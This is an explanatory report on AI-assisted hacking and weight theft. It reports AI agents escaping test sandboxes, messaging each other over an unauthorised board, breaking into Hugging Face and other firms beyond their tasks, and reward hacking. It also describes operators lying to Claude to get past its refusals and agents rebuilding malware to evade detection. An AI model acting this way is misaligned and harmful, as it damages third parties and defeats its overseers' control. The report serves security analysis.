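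A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had fixed it. AISLE gave seven models the corrected code, most of them three times, and only one correctly judged it safe every time. Three got it wrong on all three attempts.

False alarms matter a great deal because most code has no serious flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and a model flags every flawed function but also half of the sound ones. It raises 10 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so

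share of alarms that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 4,995) ≈ 0.2%.

If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound functions, the share of alarms that were real flaws would rise to about 9%. Either way, the alarms need testing before they reach a maintainer. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another AI security company, told Nolan that the hard part is finding flaws among millions of lines of code and verifying them, and that Anthropic claimed to have automated both.

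Fort argues that the surrounding system can do this work with an ordinary model. Anthropic's own method, after all, gives each agent one file to focus on and filters the results. AISLE's record of discoveries supports his argument better than its test does. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says AISLE used widely available models to find 20 of the 23 zero-days disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In the last of those releases, AISLE received credit for five flaws and Anthropic for one of the same five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

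The software's maintainers assigned these public credits, but Fort chose which projects to compare. Readers can't tell from the tally how hard Anthropic searched OpenSSL or how much AISLE's specialists contributed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier also rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Fort does not claim to match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

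Skilled teams, including attackers, can evidently find serious flaws without a restricted model. Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in building exploits and in how little expertise its user needs. Restricting it therefore holds back beginners more than professionals.

### The race after a patch

Once a patch is published, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out the flaw it fixes, and exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. Developing one of these "N-day" exploits used to take scarce experts days or weeks. In a 2020 analysis of 25 such flaws by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

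Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster Anthropic's models could develop exploits for publicly known flaws, with the company's safeguards switched off. They used 18 security patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, a model had three tries and was given the code change, the severity rating and runnable versions of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access. To prove the flaw, the model had to write a test that crashed the old version but not the new one.

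Mythos Preview proved 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40. It then built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, proved 11 flaws but built only two exploits.

The second experiment used 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is secret. Microsoft disclosed the flaws after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview triggered a crash with 18 of them within six hours. For eight, it built complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model built a complete exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had judged unlikely or less likely to be exploited.

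The danger to users depends on how these times compare with the speed of patching:

time exposed = time until the machine has the patch − time until an attacker has an exploit.

The fixes for the Firefox flaws appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. An attacker who needed two weeks to build an exploit would have had five days to use it before the release, while one who needed an hour would have had almost all 19. Firefox is among the faster projects, and Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor updates. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues note that businesses often take weeks or months to patch their software.

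The study concludes that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, which overstates its results, since Mythos Preview succeeded with only 16 of 39 patches. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's engine alone, so a real attacker would still have to escape the sandbox. The Windows exploits require an account on the machine. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, an attacker needs only one exploit that works, and the study shows that building one no longer has to take weeks. Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, more than by any other method, according to the security blog Hive Security.

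### Who gains first

Software makers are well placed to find flaws because they have the source code, can search it before release, and started early. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* dates the first real-world zero-day found by Big Sleep, Google's flaw-hunting agent, to late 2024. Attackers, however, need only one usable flaw and don't have to write reports or test patches.

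Automated repair has also improved. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help, and together the finalists repaired most of the flaws the organisers had planted. Outside a contest, a program's maintainers still have to decide whether a report is right and whether a repair breaks anything else.

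Companies that own their code can patch flaws fastest. Anthropic reported that customers patched over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. Volunteer maintainers are much slower. Between the May and November counts, Anthropic sent them about 149 reports a week, and they patched about 23 flaws a week. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

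Bad reports make the queue longer. Fort blames them for the end of a programme that paid people for reporting flaws in curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. When curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, received five supposedly confirmed flaws from a Mythos scan, his team found that one was a real, low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. By VulnCheck's later count, curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. Curl is unusually well tested, so scans of other projects may produce a higher share of real flaws, but someone still has to spend time checking each false report.

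Glasswing gave defenders a head start of only about five months, if Anthropic was right in September that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could hack about as well as Mythos. By around then, Anthropic had counted 421 patched flaws in open-source projects. Discovery has continued to speed up. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and says the model finds flaws better than its predecessor.

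Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the end, as they did from fuzzers, which feed software random input to find faults. This is plausible for browsers and cloud services, whose makers can find flaws and deliver fixes themselves. It is much less plausible for industrial controllers, medical equipment and cheap connected devices, whose owners may be able to interrupt them only at fixed times or may depend on the manufacturer for every update.

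One flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but a device with the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer prepares an update and its owner installs it. That update may never come if the manufacturer has closed or dropped support, and attackers can still use the published fix to locate the flaw.

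## What has AI-assisted hacking done outside the laboratory?

Spies and criminals have used AI models to break into real organisations, and AI developers' own agents have broken into others by accident during hacking tests. The two kinds of incident are evidence of different things. Spies and criminals choose their victims and mostly use public models, whose safeguards they have to get past. Nobody had asked the developers' agents to attack the organisations they hit.

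### The GTG-1002 campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected on its own platform in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

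The group had built a control program around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. An operator entered a target, and the program split the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Most of the hacking tools were free programs that security testers use routinely. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such attacks, but the operators lied to it about the purpose of the work. The deception worked until their sustained activity led to their detection.

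Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the most consequential moves, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to go deeper and choosing which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database and the operator five to 20 minutes. Combining the longest human time with the shortest machine time gives the largest share a person could have contributed in each example:

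10 minutes ÷ (10 + 60) minutes ≈ 14%

20 minutes ÷ (20 + 120) minutes ≈ 14%

Neither figure includes the work of building the control program. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring uplift in the case, but it is an investigator's estimate that isn't based on a comparison.

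Claude's reports to the operators were unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that such errors may explain why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded. Anthropic called the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors have probably become less common since then, because an agent that misjudged its progress so often could hardly have completed AISI's long simulated attacks.

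### What outside experts doubted

Anthropic's public report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, considered this a serious gap. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with technology firms and research labs.

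Jen Easterly, former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools would have done just as well. Her objection matters most for judging uplift, and Anthropic has published nothing that answers it. Beaumont's point about old techniques is less damaging, because a small staff that can run familiar attacks on 30 organisations at once is still dangerous.

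Anthropic also expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored without publishing its reasons, as analysts from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute observed in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025). Klein gave CyberScoop some of those reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said its members worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, since many private contractors would keep them too. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but the public cannot verify it.

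Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She speculated that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. Another possibility is that they accepted the risk because Claude was the best tool available to them.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse. Four of them show the range of people involved.

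| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 organisations targeted; email taken from at least eight |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment | Data on about 200 organisations taken through one software supplier, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records taken |
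| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted; internal access to at least 14 |

Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, European defence and diplomatic bodies, and companies that make military drones. It stole the complete development software for a vision system from one drone supplier and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

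The Russian group used AI at every stage. It had Claude research targets, set up the websites and servers for deceptive emails, run commands inside victims' networks, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer did.

This automation threatens a common defence. Security companies publish signatures, patterns that identify known malware, and attackers used to need skilled labour to replace the malware each new signature identified. If agents do that work, signatures hinder attackers much less. Anthropic says capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can deploy them, but it gives no figures for how long the rebuilt malware stayed hidden. Defences that look for suspicious behaviour, and not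 just for known files, should hold up better.

Microsoft provides some independent support for Anthropic's account. Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its own report on one of the group's methods, which Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. The method used hotel guest networks to reach travellers' devices. However, only Anthropic could see the instructions the group gave to Claude.

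Anthropic draws two main trends from its cases. The first is that individuals and small groups ran campaigns against many victims that, in its judgement, would have needed teams of specialists a year earlier. The activist in the table found and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and got inside a third of the organisations on the target list. GTG-1002, a state-backed group, got inside only a handful of its 30 targets. But political parties and small media outlets are probably much easier to enter than large technology companies, so the two rates are weak evidence of who was the better hacker or how much the models had improved.

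The other trend is toward autonomy, with AI carrying out or coordinating the attack in most of the cases instead of just answering questions. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

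Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the harm an attack caused did not depend on how autonomously the AI acted. It also reports that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Attackers mostly got in by familiar routes: stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails. AI made these attacks cheaper, so organisations that criminals would once have ignored are now worth attacking.

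Anthropic's cases show criminals running broad campaigns at a speed and scale that used to require a state's resources. Anthropic goes further and concludes that criminals and state groups now differ mainly in their intentions rather than in sophistication. The cases don't establish that, because none of them shows criminals staying hidden for months inside a well-defended ministry. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks states keep an edge in long, targeted operations, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

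All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or with Fable, its other top line of models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce their usefulness for attacks. Restricted access to Mythos must have helped too. Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects, so it may have missed some. Still, the known damage came from models weaker than the ones that did best in AISI's tests, so it gives little idea of what criminals could do with the strongest models and no safeguards.

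### Google's evidence

Google can see parts of an attack that are invisible to a company that only runs models. Its Threat Intelligence Group looks for misuse of Gemini, Google's own model, and also learns from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that organisations hire after a break-in. The group can therefore come across attacks that used other companies' models or open-weight ones.

In May 2026 Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

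Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Google's findings. In one case, an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. The agents fixed their own errors, and the attacker got thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. In another, a Chinese-linked spying group used Gemini to design an automated attack system, but Google shut down the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the system. As of early September, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

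Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, reported that agentic threats had crossed "a significant threshold". Google's analysts had found an unprotected server running a system called exploit_agent, which automates the race to exploit a flaw after its patch is released. Xiao and colleagues had measured that race in the laboratory. The system looks for the flaw behind a web application's new patch, writes an exploit and launches it without waiting for a person's approval. The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and comments in the system's files were in Russian.

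The headline *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) goes a little beyond the published evidence. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google did not disclose how many organisations were affected or explicitly show that an exploit written by the system led to the stolen data. Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee was more definite, telling Information Age that exploit_agent was the first example her group had found of attackers automating everything from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access. Google may well have unpublished evidence. Outsiders can see that an automated attack system and stolen files were on the same server, which makes a link between them likely but doesn't prove it.

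Google also examined an August attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the campaign began four days after the disclosure of two flaws and hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to list targets. The attacker took control of a victim's whole network within minutes of getting in. If the fix was released with the disclosure, an organisation that took a week to install it was exposed for three days.

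Automated attackers still leave many traces that defenders can spot. Google's analysts find that the current tools "trade stealth for velocity". This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. The tools also produce many supposed exploits that do not work. Hundreds appeared online after the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, released patches in October 2026. AI probably wrote most of them, and defenders had to spend time checking them.

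According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, sees attackers exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, though not necessarily with new methods. Anthropic interprets its own cases the same way, which lends his view some support because the two companies work from different data.

### Have successful attacks become more common?

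None of these companies has measured a rise in successful attacks caused by AI. The closest measure is Google's count of zero-days that attackers have exploited. According to TechRadar, it averaged at least eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August.

The count is limited evidence about AI. It covers exploited flaws, each of which may have one victim or thousands. Attackers may have found many of the flaws without AI, and investigators may have become better at noticing zero-days, partly because they use AI themselves. A convincing measurement would need a consistent count of confirmed break-ins over several years and information about the tools each attacker used. To calculate uplift, researchers would also have to estimate how the same attackers would have done without AI.

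Each company also has a limited view. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but it usually can't see what they do with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on their own computers. Careful attackers have good reason to run open-weight models themselves, so reports by model developers probably miss some of the most capable attackers. The system in Google's exploit_agent case, for example, combined leading commercial models with models that the operator ran locally.

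The companies also decide what to publish, and some have products to sell. Google introduced a security product, AI Threat Defense, in response to the dangers it described in November 2026. Anthropic markets Claude to defenders, and its 2025 report ends by recommending that security teams use AI. These commercial interests give each company a reason to present its most dramatic case as a turning point. They don't make the findings false, and a company that admits to criminal use of its product also damages its own reputation. Anthropic in its 2025 report and Google in its November 2026 report both announced a "first" in autonomous attacks, and the claims differ mainly in whether people still approved important steps.

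People can also mistake activity for harm. CyberScoop opened its article on GTG-1002 by stating that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that the group had targeted about 30 and breached a handful. A rise in disrupted accounts or attempted attacks may mean more damage, more failed attempts or better detection. There is strong evidence that people have stolen data with AI's help and that AI speeds up their work, but the total damage it has added is unknown.

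### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. The agents escaped through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's developer. They then used exposed passwords and other software flaws to enter parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

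METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. No person wanted Hugging Face's data or had told the agents to go there.

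Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported for Bloomberg at the end of July that the break-in took a matter of hours and involved three models. They also cited an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that the agents issued thousands of commands, many of them malformed or pointless, and made little effort to hide. The agents were therefore fast and persistent but easy for anyone watching to notice, like the criminals' tools that Google studied.

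OpenAI was not monitoring its agents closely enough. It says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

Gallagher and colleagues report that Hugging Face could not rely on an American model to analyse and repair the damage, so it used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Khaama Press reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it has strengthened its security.

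### Anthropic's three breaches and AISI's incident

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests, beginning in April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. According to Gallagher and colleagues, a model stole credentials and a database of internal production data from one organisation. In another case, a model distributed malicious software and used it to steal credentials. Anadolu Agency reported that this software ran on 15 systems.

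Anthropic's models did not need to escape their test environment to reach the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the outside company running the environment had left its internet connection open by mistake. The instructions said that the models had no internet access and that their surroundings were simulated. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

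It is still disputed whether the models had enough information to realise that the targets were real. Gallagher and colleagues say the models mistakenly believed that the attacks were part of the tests. Anthropic, however, suspects "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models met evidence of a real internet connection and interpreted it in a way that let them carry on. It also blames recklessness, since the models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic is testing these explanations by rerunning the models with small changes to their surroundings and examining their internal workings.

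Anthropic had run 141,006 hacking tests and found about one breached organisation for every 47,000. This rate is not the chance that a model will attack a real target when it can, because most of the tests presumably had no working internet connection. The rate among those that did must be far higher. A company that runs this many tests will eventually encounter even very rare errors in its setup.

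In August, AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests because of a different kind of accident. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a more secure sandbox would not have prevented the model's unauthorised actions. AISI lacked a reliable way to stop the model when it went beyond its task.

### Why the agents went beyond their tasks

Hacking tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, the same habits that lead agents to go beyond what they are allowed to do. Anthropic notes that when a task is impossible because its target is offline, an agent will often look for another way to finish it. Gallagher and colleagues describe a study by the security company Dreadnode, which found that leading models routinely cheat on hacking tests and that telling them not to doesn't reliably stop them.

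Anthropic suspects that training is part of the cause. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. To test this effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments with such loopholes, then put it into simulated versions of the summer's incidents. A second model produced the results of each action, so no real systems were at risk.

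The deliberately mistrained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, including those of outside companies. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what caused the actual breaches, since the models involved in those were trained differently. Anthropic does not think reward hacking was the only cause.

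### What the accidents add to the evidence

AISI's simulations left open whether agents could break into a working company by themselves. The accidents show that they can break into at least some companies, since agents entered the systems of Hugging Face and of Anthropic's three victims without a person directing each step. It is less clear how well those systems were defended. A criminal could not easily reproduce the conditions, because Anthropic had switched off its models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and running 1,200 agents at once takes a great deal of computing power. A state could obtain that much, and perhaps a criminal gang could too by using someone else's account.

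The accidents also showed how much the companies had relied on isolation without checking it. Anthropic admits that it had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. Its earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months. It has since added a monitor that can block an agent's action before it takes effect, and it now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every test. Failures of detection like this also matter for protecting model weights, because a company that doesn't notice its own agents leaving a test environment might also fail to notice an intruder.

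Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Gallagher and colleagues that many security professionals would consider the lapses "sloppy". Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called them negligence. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, pointed out that Anthropic discovered its breaches by looking for them. Other organisations that run agents may not have looked, and he does not think anyone knows how widespread autonomous hacking already is.

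## Who would steal frontier model weights, and what has been taken so far?

A company that guards model weights must decide which attackers it wants to stop, because measures that defeat a hobbyist do little against an intelligence service. In 2024 RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used the same classes to study theft of the methods behind models.

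| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
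| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

### How the classes work

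The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, which would pay for 370 OC4 operations or three OC5 operations at the maximum cost in the table. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking and could hardly afford one OC5 operation. These sums are only a rough guide because reusing existing tools costs a state much less than developing them.

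OC3 is the most mixed class because it includes both criminal gangs and insiders. An insider has far less money and expertise than a gang but already has access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though some of the measures differ. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service combines an insider's access with a state's resources, and so belongs in a higher class.

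RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do, which is unsurprising because states keep their best methods secret. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most dangerous attackers.

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, gives some idea of what the top class can do. It sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers used infected portable drives to get the software inside. It exploited four zero-days and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

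Stuxnet showed that a sufficiently determined state can get into a secret, disconnected facility and stay unnoticed for a long time. But Stuxnet did not have to carry terabytes of data out, as a thief of weights would.

### What each kind of thief wants

A government could use stolen weights to catch up with a rival. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the race between countries. Just Security argues that the United States has an interest in keeping capabilities copied from its models out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which China's policy of "military-civil fusion" connects to its commercial technology industry. That argument is about distillation, but it applies even more to stolen weights, because they give the thief the whole model.

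A state with plenty of chips might still prefer the methods, since it could use them in every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that amounts to

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

so a country that stole a year's worth of improvements could do with one chip what had previously taken almost three. A thief without chips, data or engineers could do little with a method except sell it. Weights therefore suit a wider range of thieves.

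If Banerjee's doubts about selling access to a stolen model are right, criminals would probably look for other ways to make money from it. They could use the model in their own frauds, or threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. ShinyHunters affiliates already make similar threats with stolen customer data. A developer that paid would have no assurance that the gang had deleted its copies.

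A competing company has the engineers and chips to profit from stolen weights or methods. But it also has customers, investors and premises within a court's jurisdiction, and running a rival's exact weights would create lasting evidence of the crime. Distilling a rival's model or hiring its former employees for what they know is less risky.

Insiders' motives are harder to predict. Some want to start a business, some believe that everyone should have the model, and others are angry with their employer. Foreign intelligence services can also recruit or threaten them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese state-linked hackers have collected the information needed to choose targets. It cites the 2015 theft of security clearance files on more than 20 million US federal employees and the theft of financial histories from the credit agency Equifax, which together could identify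 people who have both large debts and access to secrets. The writers are promoting a secure communications business and give no example of an AI employee recruited this way, but finding vulnerable people is an obvious use for such files.

### Weights that have leaked

The two leaks RAND had in mind in 2024, of Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, did not require a break-in.

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on a public forum. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it took up about 130 gigabytes, small enough for many people to download at home. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model,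 leaked by an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer.

Both companies had given the files to outsiders, one of whom passed them on. The losses show how much a company depends on everyone it gives a copy to, but they are weak evidence of whether a hacker could break into a well-guarded developer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The earlier leaks don't contradict this if "theft" means taking weights that the owner had not handed over.

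The attackers in the best-known break-in of 2026 were not after model weights. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed internal datasets and user credentials. At first OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face hosts many models, but the developers of most of them have already published the weights, so an intruder would gain little by copying them.

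### Stolen trade secrets and breached company systems

Thieves have more often taken information related to a model than the weights themselves. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. While still employed at Google, he was building AI companies in China and telling investors in Beijing that he could reproduce Google's design. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on multiple counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Cipher Brief calls this the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

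Ding took plans for the machines that train and run models, not a model or its weights. The plans could save a competitor years of engineering but would be of little use to a small criminal group. According to the US indictment, he began uploading files in May 2022, and Google discovered the full extent of the copying only at the end of 2023, even though its security team is one of the most experienced in the world.

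Outsiders have stolen source code too. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2010 *Wired* reported that hackers who broke into Google had been able to alter its source code. In 2022 Microsoft confirmed that Lapsus$, a criminal gang, had stolen some of its code. Neither incident involved model weights, but the Microsoft theft shows that criminals can steal valuable files from a large technology company.

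The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and copied details about the design of the company's technology. Employees used the forum to discuss their work, so it was a good place to look for algorithmic insights. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI told its employees and board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without links to a foreign government. That judgement may have been right, but outsiders could not check it for more than a year.

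The *International AI Safety Report* also mentions a breach of Microsoft's email. The best-known such breach became public in January 2024, when Microsoft said that Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group linked to one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, had been reading the email of some senior leaders and security staff. In March, Microsoft added that the group had used information from the stolen messages to reach some of its source code, so email theft can lead to a larger intrusion.

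In April 2026, unauthorised users also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations. As with LLMjacking, such access does not include the weights.

### Distillation campaigns

US officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on a much larger scale through distillation, a technique that also has legitimate uses. Toner notes that Google researchers developed an early form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that its common uses today include creating training data. AI companies generally accept its use by researchers who don't intend to build a competing product.

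American developers publicly described several distillation campaigns in February 2026. On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups, most of them based in China, of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and bypassing restrictions on models to extract their capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also warned that people copying the models could remove safety protections, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Examiner article's description of foreign entities "cracking into" American networks is misleading, because distillation requires only accounts that can send questions to a model.

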